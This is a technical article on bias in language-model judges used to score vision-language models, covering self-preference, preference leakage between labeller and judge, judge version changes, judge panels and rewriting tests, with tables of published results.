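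In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) got a less clear result with a text benchmark on child safety. They first checked whether individual judges failed their own family's responses less often than other families' and saw no strong pattern. But this comparison doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own family from the quality of the responses. GPT-5.4 failed on 58% of prompts, more than any other model, so a GPT-5.4 judge could be lenient toward its own responses and still fail them more often than other models' responses.

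Their regression handles this better because it adjusts for how strict each judge is and how often each model fails. Across 7,489 decisions, the log-odds coefficient for a judge from the same family was −0.350 ($p = 2 \times 10^{-9}$), so the odds of a judge calling a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the judge and model were related ($e^{-0.350} \approx 0.70$). If an unrelated judge would reject a response 30% of the time, a related judge would reject it about 23% of the time. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues concluded that this did not substantially change how the models compared. *CAREBench* therefore provides evidence that the ranking was robust, but it does not show that the judges were unbiased.

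The low figures in *MEMLENS* and *VoxMem* fit the earlier expectation that short, checkable answers leave less room for bias. But the studies also differ in their judges, models and measures, so they don't show that answer length is the cause.

### Why a judge might prefer its own text

One proposed cause is self-recognition. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models evaluate their own text alongside other text. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the models could recognise their own outputs, those with stronger recognition also showed stronger self-preference, and fine-tuning intensified both.

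A second explanation doesn't require the judge to identify the author. A model writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so its own text will usually look likely to it again when it acts as a judge. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that judges overrate such text. Researchers often measure this familiarity as perplexity, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

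where $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The twofold difference in probability per token that Awuni and colleagues found corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and 4 for other answers.

Likelihood explains family preference more naturally than self-recognition does, because related models can assign high probability to the same phrases even if neither wrote them. It would also apply to a student model that has learned to write like its labeller. But likelihood probably isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared judges' own outputs with other outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio where values above 1 indicate self-preference.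 Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. On the programming benchmark, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. This suggests that recognition also plays a role, although easily recognised outputs may differ in other ways too.

A judge can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the content. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), Mahbub and Feng found that replacing words with synonyms reduced both self-recognition and self-preference. They then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer to remove the remaining differences in style, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once style no longer distinguishes the two. For VLMs, this would make the beekeeper harder to correct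 for than a favourite phrase, because rewording the caption would not help if Gemini still judged that the beekeeper was there.

### When self-preference is deserved

Some self-preference is deserved, as *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found for text models. If a VLM hallucinates less than the models it is compared with and judges accurately, it should give its own descriptions higher scores on average.

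Even when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one, who wrote the answer may have little to do with it. If the judge can't solve the problem, it may be unable to tell which answer is right, and might choose another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes that comparison. After this correction, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference measured, so many of the cases removed were weak.

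Open-ended answers are harder to sort in this way because they have no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied self-preference on such tasks, using verdicts from uninvolved models as the standard. That standard fails if the uninvolved models share the judge's preferences or errors. Image descriptions are easier to check than most open-ended text, since a person can look at the photograph and see that there is no beekeeper. But how much detail to include and which object to mention first are matters of preference, and a judge from the same family may have learned the same preferences as the model that wrote the description.

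## Swapping the judge on saved outputs

The most direct check for circular inflation is to have an unrelated judge score the same answers. The check uses the answers the student gave before and after training, so it needs no new training. On MMHal-Bench, there are 192 answers to score, 96 from each version of the student.

### The procedure

The first step is to generate the answers once and save them with the model checkpoint, decoding settings, questions, images and reference answers.

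The scoring conditions also have to stay fixed. Every judge should get the same prompt and rubric, and the record should include each judge's exact dated version. Shuffling the answers from before and after training into one batch, with nothing to show which is which, helps because if a provider changes something partway through the run, the change affects both sets about equally.

The next step is to compare gains rather than absolute scores by calculating the excess gain, which is the gain under the original judge minus the gain under the second.

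With 96 questions, this estimate is imprecise. The excess gain is the mean, across questions, of the change in rating under the original judge minus the change under the second judge. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these 96 differences divided by $\sqrt{96}$. If the standard deviation were 1.5 rating points (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error would be 0.15 and the 95% interval would extend about 0.3 in each direction. Silkie's total gain was 0.13, so swapping the judge on MMHal-Bench alone probably couldn't show how much of it was circular. Halving the interval would require four times as many questions.

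Each judge should also score the saved answers more than once, since repeated runs can differ by as much as the effect being measured. Amirloo and colleagues list the untrained LLaVA 1.6-7B at 2.95 under text-only GPT-4 in most of their results, but at 3.06 in one comparison, without explaining the difference. The two baselines are almost identical on POPE (86.40 and 86.41), which needs no language model as judge. The change of 0.11 may therefore come from new answers, new judgments or both. Scoring the same saved answers repeatedly would have separated the two sources.

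**Replies without a usable rating.** Judges sometimes refuse, give two ratings or leave the rating out. If a script records such replies as 0 for five answers that deserved a 4, the mean falls by 20/96, or 0.21 points, which is more than Silkie gained. Failures can also favour one version of the student, for instance if longer answers make the judge run out of space before giving a rating.

A reasonable rule, fixed before scoring, is to repeat a failed request up to three times and, if it still fails, drop that question for both versions of the student and for every judge. The results should include the number of failures for each judge and student. It's also worth recalculating the gain with the missing ratings set to 0 and then to 6, because two missing ratings for the trained student can move its mean by up to 0.125.

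### Choosing the second judge

The second judge must come from a different model family than the labeller, be about as capable as the original judge, and have the same access to the image. These requirements can conflict.

Choosing a judge from a different company is only a first step in ruling out shared lineage, as the mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 showed. The student's base model matters too. Silkie started from Qwen-VL-Chat, so a Qwen judge might favour its answers before training. If training on GPT-4V's preferences then made the answers less like Qwen's, that favouritism would shrink and the Qwen judge would understate the real gain. Part of the difference between the gains measured by the GPT and Qwen judges would then come from Qwen favouritism, even though it would look like GPT favouritism.

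A judge's skill can be checked on answers that people have already labelled. Amirloo and colleagues tested two open models on held-out RLHF-V pairs, and LLaVA 1.6-34B agreed with the human-derived preference 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the 7B version. The larger model also agreed with more of GPT-4V's preferences in VLFeedback (91% versus 79%), but this could reflect either skill or biases it shares with GPT-4V. LLaVA 1.6-34B very likely learned from GPT-4-written data, so it would be a poor choice for this swap despite its skill.

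Another easy test is to have a candidate judge score models whose ranking is fairly certain. Text-only GPT-4 scored the 7B, 13B and 34B versions of LLaVA 1.6 without preference training at 2.95, 3.23 and 3.50, and GPT-4o, given the image, scored them at 2.75, 3.18 and 3.46. A judge that can't rank these three correctly is unlikely to measure a smaller gain from preference training.

If the original judge is text-only and the second one receives the photograph, any change in the gain could come from the judge's model family or from its access to the image. Running both the GPT judge and the unrelated judge with and without the image separates the two effects. Comparing the two judges when both have the image shows the effect of model family, and comparing the two GPT runs shows the effect of the image.

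### Apple's comparison of preference sets

Amirloo and colleagues provide the most useful published example of rescoring in this area, although they changed the judge to fix errors, not to test for circularity. When they compared two models' results on MMHal-Bench, they disagreed with 21 of the 96 scores. The text-only judge had missed some hallucinations, marked some correct answers as hallucinated, and often underrated how helpful an answer was.

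Amirloo and colleagues' alternative, MMHALBench-Vision, gives GPT-4o the image as well as the object list and human reference. The questions, judge's prompt and scoring scale are unchanged. They compared its scores with human judgment, found that they reflected true hallucinations better, and relied mainly on them from then on.

They used both judges to score LLaVA 1.6-7B after DPO training on three preference sets: VLFeedback and POVID, which rely on GPT-4V, and RLHF-V, which relies on human corrections. The table gives each score with the gain over the model before DPO in brackets. The last column gives LLaVA-Bench scores for comparison.

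| Training data | MMHal-Bench, text-only GPT-4 | MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o with the image | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.85 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 examples | 2.92 (−0.03) | 3.00 (+0.25) | 83.10 |
| POVID, 5,000 examples | 2.93 (−0.02) | 2.93 (+0.18) | 81.89 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 examples | 3.25 (+0.30) | 3.35 (+0.60) | 72.09 |
| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 2.96 (+0.01) | 2.99 (+0.24) | 90.55 |
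| POVID, all 17,000 | 3.16 (+0.21) | 3.07 (+0.32) | 78.05 |
| RLHF-V, all 5,700 | 3.15 (+0.20) | 3.26 (+0.51) | 70.58 |

The VLFeedback student scores nearly the same under both judges (2.92 and 3.00 with 5,000 examples). But the base model scores 0.20 lower under the second judge, so the student's gain over it rises from roughly zero to 0.25.

The gains from GPT-labelled and human-labelled training rose by about the same amount under the new judge, so the rise for GPT-labelled training is not evidence that the new judge favours it. With 5,000 examples each, RLHF-V scored 0.33 higher than VLFeedback under the text-only judge and 0.35 higher under the judge with the image. The 0.02 difference between these leads is the interaction between judge and labeller, and it is far too small to distinguish from zero on 96 questions.

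A better explanation for the larger gains is that the judge with the image caught errors in the base model's outputs that the text-only judge had missed. Switching judges lowered the untrained 7B model's score by 0.20 points, but lowered the untrained 13B and 34B models' scores by only about 0.05 each. The low 7B score probably wasn't due to chance, because GPT-4o gave that model only 2.71 in the other baseline comparison. If preference training removed some of these errors, a judge with the image would show a larger gain regardless of who labelled the data.

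Another experiment by Amirloo and colleagues shows how much a judge's access to the image can affect the score. Their method BDHS creates rejected answers by hiding most of the image from the student, so it has to guess. One student trained this way mentioned more of the objects known to be in the test images (recall rose from 68% to 76%). Its MMHal-Bench score fell by 0.34 under the text-only judge but by only 0.04 under GPT-4o with the image. A judge that can't see the image is at particular risk of underrating a student that adds many correct details.

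The results on the full datasets were slightly different. POVID and RLHF-V practically tied under the text-only judge (3.16 and 3.15), but RLHF-V led by 0.19 when GPT-4o judged with the image. We'd expect a shift in this direction if POVID's GPT-written training text had raised its score under the text-only judge. But the difference is small and comes from one run of each student, and the datasets also differ in size and in how their makers built the pairs.

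On MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, both GPT judges rated the student trained on RLHF-V's human corrections higher than the VLFeedback student. On LLaVA-Bench, which measures overall quality, the VLFeedback student scored 11 points higher when each student was trained on 5,000 examples. The gap was 20 points with the full datasets, though VLFeedback's is 14 times larger.

So a GPT judge doesn't automatically favour GPT-labelled training, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark's scoring criteria. LLaVA-Bench scores cover detail as well as accuracy. The RLHF-V student mentioned fewer of the objects in the images than the base model did (recall fell from 68% to 65%), which could both reduce its hallucinations and make its descriptions less detailed. That would explain both results without any favouritism. But circular inflation would also be hardest to notice in VLFeedback's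 lead on LLaVA-Bench, because GPT-4V's preferences about tone and detail can affect that score more.

None of this tests the effect of using an independent judge, because both judges are GPT models and only one of them was given the image. An unrelated judge might put RLHF-V even further ahead on MMHal-Bench, or shrink VLFeedback's lead on LLaVA-Bench.

### When only the judge's version changes

Suppose a student trained on GPT-4V's labels gains 0.4 points under an old GPT-4 version and 0.2 under a new GPT model. The 0.2-point difference isn't a reliable measure of circular inflation, because the two judges are still related and successive versions of the same model can score quite differently for reasons unrelated to the student.

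Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such differences in text. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals with the same prompt. They describe a judge of version $v$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

where $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the item $x$ on separate criteria, $w_v$ gives the weight of each criterion, $b_v$ is general leniency, and $g_v$ turns the total into a rating. Each part has a different effect on a measured gain.

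If only the leniency $b_v$ changes, and ratings rise linearly with the total, the change cancels when we subtract the base model's score, but a change in the weights does not. Suppose (with invented numbers) that training improves accuracy by 0.5 and reduces detail by 0.5. The measured gain is zero if the judge weights them equally, but 0.3 if it gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2. If $g_v$ becomes flat, the judge gives almost everything the same rating, so real gains don't show up in the scores.

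Zhang and Yang found something close to each case:

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6:** The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mostly a general shift, though individual proposals still changed places.
- **Gemma 3 to 4:** The new version was stricter on the weakest third of proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on the strongest third by 0.43.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2:** The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed.

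The Gemma result is the most worrying for comparisons of gains. If an item improved enough to move from the weakest third to the strongest, the new version would measure an improvement about 1.23 standard deviations larger than the old one. Subtracting a baseline can't remove this difference because it depends on the item's quality.

A routine check could easily miss the Mistral failure. All 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score, and the explanations were specific to each proposal. The new version could still list defects that distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but its final score no longer reflected them. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version still separated good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge that works well on one task needs to be checked separately on another.

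Newer versions weren't consistently stricter, either. GPT-5.5 gave scores 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did on a small test set and 0.73 lower on a larger one. Switching from DeepSeek's "flash" model to a "pro" model, a change of tier as well as version, raised scores by 0.42.

Before adopting a new judge version, Zhang and Yang recommend running about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples with known good and bad items. They advise against using the new version if more than half the scores are identical or if the scores barely separate good items from bad ones. If it reorders the items more than repeated runs of the same version do, everything needs rescoring. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, a simple correction may be enough. They set these thresholds by convention and tested them mostly on research proposals, so a VLM benchmark would need its own examples,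 such as image descriptions that people have already checked for hallucinations.

MMHal-Bench's original judge, gpt-4-0314, is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the early scores exactly. *SHIELD*, which presents a training-free method for reducing hallucination, sensibly rescored both the untreated LLaVA 1.5-7B and its own version with a newer GPT-4. With the method, the mean score rose from 2.21 to 2.65 and the hallucination rate fell from 70% to 61%. However, the paper identifies the judge only as the latest version of GPT-4, a description that will refer to different models over time.

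Jeong and colleagues, using GPT-4.1 mini, give the untreated LLaVA 1.5-7B a mean of 2.76 and a hallucination rate of 51%. If we put these results in one table with SHIELD's, SHIELD's improved model would look worse than the untreated one. The judges differ, but the answers were also generated differently. SHIELD's baseline sampled words according to their probabilities, while the ReWEIGH baseline appears to have taken the most probable word each time. Saved answers from either group would let someone else separate the effect of the judge from the effect of how the words were chosen.

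Small gains are especially vulnerable to a change in judge version. ReWEIGH raised LLaVA 1.5's mean score from 2.76 to 2.78 and reduced hallucinated answers from 49 to 47 out of 96, a drop that two borderline ratings could erase. PAI, another method in the same comparison, cut hallucinated answers to 42 but lowered the mean to 2.28, so a comparison of judges should include both measures.

Results by question type can also show where a gain came from. About half of SHIELD's 0.44-point gain came from the 12 questions about the environment, where the mean rose from 2.17 to 3.92. Scores on attributes and on absent objects fell slightly. If a second judge scored only the environment answers differently, the total gain could fall by half. A person could read the 24 before-and-after answers to those questions in about an hour.

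When a provider announces that it will retire a judge, researchers can score their saved answers with both the old and the new version while both are available. Once the old version is gone, they can only quote its scores. But comparing two GPT versions only links old results to new ones. Amirloo et al., SHIELD and Jeong et al. all used OpenAI judges on MMHal-Bench, so their results don't show what gains they would have found with a Gemini, Claude or Qwen judge.

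### When judges agree on the order but not the labels

Two judge models can give different hallucination rates and still rank answers in the same order. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) replaced a Llama 3.1 judge with a Qwen judge in a test of whether 46 measures of a text model's uncertainty could predict its hallucinations. The two judges mostly gave the same labels on short answers and on questions about things that don't exist. On long answers, Qwen marked fewer as hallucinated, but the ranking of the answers by quality and the conclusions about the uncertainty measures stayed the same.

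The two judges came from different model families, and two of the three models that wrote the answers were Llama models, so the stable order is mildly reassuring. But the swap doesn't test circular inflation, because none of those models had been trained on either judge's feedback for the experiment. The judges also checked claims against retrieved text, which different judges can more easily interpret the same way than a photograph.

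The practical problem on MMHal-Bench is the cut-off between ratings of 2 and 3, which decides whether an answer counts as hallucinated. If, for example, judge B always rated an answer exactly one point higher than judge A, the two judges would rank the answers in the same order.

| | Ratings before training | Ratings after training | Gain in mean | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 75% to 50% |
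| Judge B | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 50% to 0% |

The mean rises by the same amount under both judges, but the hallucination rate falls twice as much under judge B. If judge B were related to the labeller, the extra 25 percentage points would look like inflation, even though the judge was equally lenient before and after training. Comparing only hallucination rates when swapping judges can therefore suggest inflation where there is none, or hide real inflation if the leniency has the opposite effect.

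The individual ratings help distinguish these cases. If one judge is more lenient overall, it should rate answers from before and after training higher by similar amounts. If it gives the extra points mainly to answers from after training, general leniency can't explain them. People can then read the answers that changed category under one judge but not the other, which is much less work than labelling the whole benchmark.

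### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces the influence of each one. If five judges count equally and only one gives the student an unearned 0.2 points, the student's average gain is inflated by 0.04. If three of the five share that bias, the inflation is 0.12, and if all five share it, the inflation remains 0.2. A panel therefore helps only to the extent that its members have different biases.

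*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* tested this on image captions with its Pomms panel. A selection procedure added one model at a time, and a simple regression used human ratings from the Nebula dataset to learn each model's weight. The table compares GPT-4o with panels of increasing size. Agreement with people is Kendall's $\tau_b$ multiplied by 100, which is higher when the judge and the human raters rank more pairs of captions in the same order. A self-preference score closer to zero is better.

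| Judge or panel | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| Adding Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| Adding Qwen2.5-VL | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| Adding Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

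The researchers chose the five-member panel because its self-preference score of 0.15 was the closest to zero. Its agreement with people was about the same as GPT-4o's on Nebula and 2.5 points lower on Flickr8k-Expert. Flickr8k-Expert is the harder test of whether the panel works on new data, because the ratings used to set the weights came from Nebula. The panel may have lost some accuracy there in becoming more neutral. The 0.15 probably understates its self-preference a little, because the researchers used the same score to pick the panel.

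Adding judges to the panel didn't always reduce bias. The first addition, InternVL2.5, had the strongest self-preference of the twelve models in the study, and the two-member panel was more biased than GPT-4o alone. The bias score also rose from 0.15 to 0.52 when Qwen2.5-VL joined. Two existing members, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, are also Qwen-based, so these models' preference for one another may explain the rise, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

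An overall score near zero can also hide preferences for individual models. The five-member panel still favoured DeepSeek-VL2 (0.67) and marked down LLaVA-OneVision (−0.90), although both were members. It favoured GPT-4o much less than GPT-4o favoured itself (0.23 compared with 1.08). This suggests that a panel may reduce one judge's self-preference in captions, but the study didn't test whether it would also remove a preference for student models trained on GPT-4o's feedback.

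For such a student, the weakness of the five-member panel is that it includes GPT-4o itself and DeepSeek-VL2, whose caption preferences partly match GPT-4o's. To estimate circular inflation, the panel should exclude the labeller and models like it, and their scores should be reported separately for comparison. The remaining members need the same lineage check as a single second judge.

Reporting the gain under each judge is more informative than reporting only the panel's average. Suppose a GPT-labelled student gains 0.4 points under a GPT judge and 0.2 under each of three unrelated judges. That pattern suggests favouritism by the GPT judge. If the three unrelated judges instead give gains of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, their average is still 0.2, but their results differ from one another as much as they differ from GPT's. The next step would be to find out which answers they score differently, since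 a larger panel could make the average look more certain without resolving those differences.

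## Testing whether style carries the gain

Swapping judges can show that a related judge measures a larger gain than an unrelated one, but not why. One possible cause is style. To test this, a model or a person rewrites the saved answers, changing the tone, format or wording but keeping every claim about the image, and the same judge scores them again. If the gain shrinks, part of it probably came from style.

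### How to run a rewriting test

The answers from before and after training both need rewriting, or the rewriter's style would affect only one side of the comparison. The rewriter should have no known link to the labeller or the judge, and it shouldn't receive the image, because it could then correct the student's mistakes. It should follow the same instruction for every answer, such as to use plain sentences without greetings, praise, lists or bold type.

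Here is an invented answer about the MMHal-Bench photograph of bare toast. Suppose the photograph doesn't show a plate.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Good question! Looking closely, there doesn't appear to be any strawberry jam here. Instead, the image shows a slice of toast with a lovely golden-brown surface, resting on a white plate. |
| Sound rewrite | There appears to be no strawberry jam. The image shows a slice of toast with a golden-brown surface on a white plate. |
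| Faulty rewrite | There is no strawberry jam. The image shows a slice of golden-brown toast. |

The sound rewrite drops the greeting and the word "lovely" but keeps the hedge about the jam and all the claims, including the false one about the plate. The faulty rewrite turns a hallucinated answer into a correct one by deleting the false claim. If the rewriter often did this, it would help the untrained student more than the trained one, because the untrained student presumably makes more false claims. The gain would then shrink even if style had not contributed to it.

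Someone has to check that each rewrite makes the same claims as the original. One way is to list every claim in both, including any hedges, and compare the lists. A model can do a first pass, but 192 short answers are few enough for a person to check them all. If a claim has changed and a second attempt at the rewrite doesn't fix it, that question should be dropped for both versions of the student.

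Scoring the original and rewritten answers with two judges gives more information than using the related judge alone. These gains are invented:

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain under the related judge | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Gain under the independent judge | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Excess gain | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Rewriting lowers the gain by 0.05 even under the independent judge, which suggests that both judges give higher scores for some features of the student's new style. The excess gain halves to 0.10, so style accounted for about half of the estimated circular inflation. The rest could come from shared errors, preferences about what to include, or stylistic features that survived the rewriting. A real test would need a larger question set than MMHal-Bench to detect differences this small.

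### Results from text models

Li, Sun and colleagues tested their text students by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the responses to remove, in separate conditions, style (such as tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation habits), format, or wording (such as the choice of synonyms). Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. The table gives the preference leakage score for each pair of labellers.

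| Responses | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini by about half. The score for GPT-4o and Llama barely changed, but that pair had almost no leakage to remove. This is decent evidence that surface features account for a good part of the leakage between text models.

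The experiment is weaker evidence about which features matter. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the three reductions add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score, so they must overlap. The instructions may have removed some of the same features, or any rewrite by Qwen may make two students sound more alike. A neutral paraphrase, with no instruction to remove any particular feature, would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

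Li, Sun and colleagues call the effect of wording minor. That fits the results for the Llama and Gemini pair, but for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair the score fell by more than a third. They also suggest that GPT judges respond more to style and Llama judges more to format. But the scores for the style and format conditions never differ by more than 1.4 points, and rewording the judges' instructions had moved an earlier score by ten points.

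Much of the leakage also remained after style was removed. About half of the GPT-4o and Gemini score was left, and over three quarters of the Llama and Gemini score. No condition removed style, format and wording together, so we don't know how much of the remaining leakage came from surface features.

In another experiment by the same group, paraphrasing did not reduce the judge's error bias. The group used pairs of responses that people had already compared, each including one from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Error bias is the rate at which the judge chose the student's response when people preferred the other one, minus the rate of the opposite mistake. It was 17.8 without paraphrasing, 18.7 with it, and 7.3 with a correction based on a separate set of examples. The measure includes errors made for any reason, such as a bias toward detailed responses, which paraphrasing wouldn't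 remove.

### Judges couldn't recognise their students' text

A judge can favour its student's text without recognising it. Li, Sun and colleagues asked each judge to identify its own student's responses, first one at a time and then in pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4o was right on 41.0% of single responses and 52.0% of pairs, Gemini on 53.2% and 44.2%, and Llama on 41.8% and 29.8%. Llama's 29.8% is far enough below 50% that it may have been able to tell the texts apart but attributed them to the wrong model.

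The three students' responses did differ in ways a program could learn. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on some of them. It then correctly identified which student wrote a new response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is a poor test for leakage. But the classifier's success doesn't show that the judges rewarded the features it used, and some of those features may have been content rather than style.

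A classifier could also help check a rewriting test on VLMs. Researchers could train it to distinguish a student's answers before and after training, using answers about images outside the benchmark, and then run it on the rewritten answers. If its accuracy barely falls, the rewriting has probably left much of the style in place. Accuracy needn't fall to 50%, because the two sets of answers should still make different claims.

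### Length and GPT-4V's text in VLFeedback

For vision-language students, the closest published evidence comes from two controls in VLFeedback, which Li and colleagues used to test whether a simple rule could replace GPT-4V's ratings. They trained one student on pairs in which the longest response was always chosen and a random shorter one rejected. They trained the other on pairs in which GPT-4V's own response was always chosen. They had reported the same controls in 2023 with somewhat different scores.

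| Training given to Qwen-VL-Chat | MMHal-Bench, 2023 version | MMHal-Bench, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| DPO, longest response chosen | 2.59 | 2.73 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's response chosen | 2.81 | 2.76 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| SFT on GPT-4V's responses | not reported | 3.30 |

Both controls scored below the untrained model. Silkie's answers grew from an average of 22.3 words to 27.3, but if GPT-4 simply rewarded length, we'd expect the student trained on the longest responses to have gained too. Li and colleagues conclude that VLMs may not commonly raise their scores just by giving longer answers. They add that longer answers usually contain more hallucinations, which makes Silkie's higher score more impressive.

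However, the controls may have failed because the training went badly. Li and colleagues found that both overfitted easily. The student trained to prefer GPT-4V's responses also tended to give detailed answers where the question required a fixed format. In the 2024 version, its score on the perception half of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, fell from 1439.1 to 1210.0, whereas in the 2023 version the same control's score rose slightly, from 1440.5 to 1460.9. A student whose performance dropped this much could lose points on MMHal-Bench even if the judge favored its style.

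The SFT result suggests the opposite. Training the student to reproduce GPT-4V's responses raised its MMHal-Bench score by 0.41, about three times Silkie's gain. We'd expect this if GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles GPT-4V's, and it fits the finding that, in text models, SFT causes far more leakage than DPO on ranked answers. But the student also had the highest MME perception score in the comparison (1582.5), so some of the improvement was probably real. Its scores fell on MME's cognition questions and on two reasoning benchmarks, MathVista and MMMU.

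Another reason to doubt the 3.30 is that copying GPT-4V can make a student both more detailed and less accurate. When researchers fine-tuned the RLHF-V student on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and people found hallucinations in 62.5% of its MMHal-Bench answers, up from 52.1%. This result comes from a different student and different data, so it doesn't show that the Qwen student hallucinated more. But it makes the SFT student's answers a particularly good place to try the rewriting test.

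### Judges that reward detail over accuracy

A judge's preference for detail is harder to remove than its preference for tone, because each added detail is a claim that the rewriter has to keep. In April 2026, Zou and colleagues measured this preference, which they call informativeness bias, on two sets of answer pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o first labeled the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. The researchers then took the judge's rate of agreement with people when people preferred the more informative answer, and subtracted its rate when people preferred the less informative one.

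On the first set, GPT-4o as judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer but only 26.3% of the time when they didn't, a bias of 59.0 points. Difficult pairs alone can't explain the 26.3%, since guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was almost the same with the image (66.5%) as without it (65.5%).

In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One was that the name wasn't visible, and the other included a name and the claim that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that the name could not be determined.

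More informative answers are often longer, so the researchers also measured the bias on pairs of nearly equal length:

| Judge | Informativeness bias, all pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Most of the bias remained, so telling a judge to ignore length, or trimming answers to the same length, won't remove it.

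All four judges have this bias, so swapping judges can fail to reveal it. If training on GPT-4V's preferences makes a student model add plausible but false details, GPT-4o and Llama may both reward them.

The judges' bias toward detail also differs in strength. A more detailed student could gain more under GPT-4o than under Gemini 2.5 Flash because GPT-4o gives higher scores for detail, and swapping the judge would make this look like family favouritism. The crossed design avoids this mistake if the student trained on Gemini's feedback is equally detailed.

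Zou and colleagues found a partial remedy for judge bias. They first had the judge write its own answer and use it as a reference. This reduced GPT-4o's bias to 48.9 points, but overall accuracy fell slightly because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. Their better method, BIRCH, has the judge correct both candidate answers against the image and merge them into one reference. In their example, the judge changes an unsupported "Boeing 747" to a commercial airliner whose exact model cannot be confirmed. The judge then compares the original answers with the merged reference.

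BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and cut its bias to 44.8 points. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 45.3% of the time, a large improvement but still no better than guessing. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison in a test with one open model. It also doesn't fix shared blind spots, because the judge writes the reference. If GPT-4o misreads the image in the same way as a GPT labeller did, the reference can contain the same mistake.

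**Judges that neglect the image.** Another benchmark from April 2026, *MM-JudgeBias*, tests whether judges use all the material they receive. It has 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks, and 26 models scored answers from 1 to 10 before and after one of nine changes. One change replaces the image with an unrelated one, which should lower the score. If the score goes from $y$ to $\hat{y}$, the measure is the average of

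$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

which is the share of the possible drop that actually occurred. A fall from 9 to 5, for example, gives 4/8, or 0.5.

With the wrong image, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.959 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.955, but GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.296 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.160. All five OpenAI models tested scored 0.337 or lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored only 0.217, so the difference isn't purely between companies. *MM-JudgeBias* didn't vary how detailed the answers were, so it doesn't measure informativeness bias. But a judge that barely reacts to the wrong picture has to base its score mostly on the text, so style and unsupported detail can influence it more.

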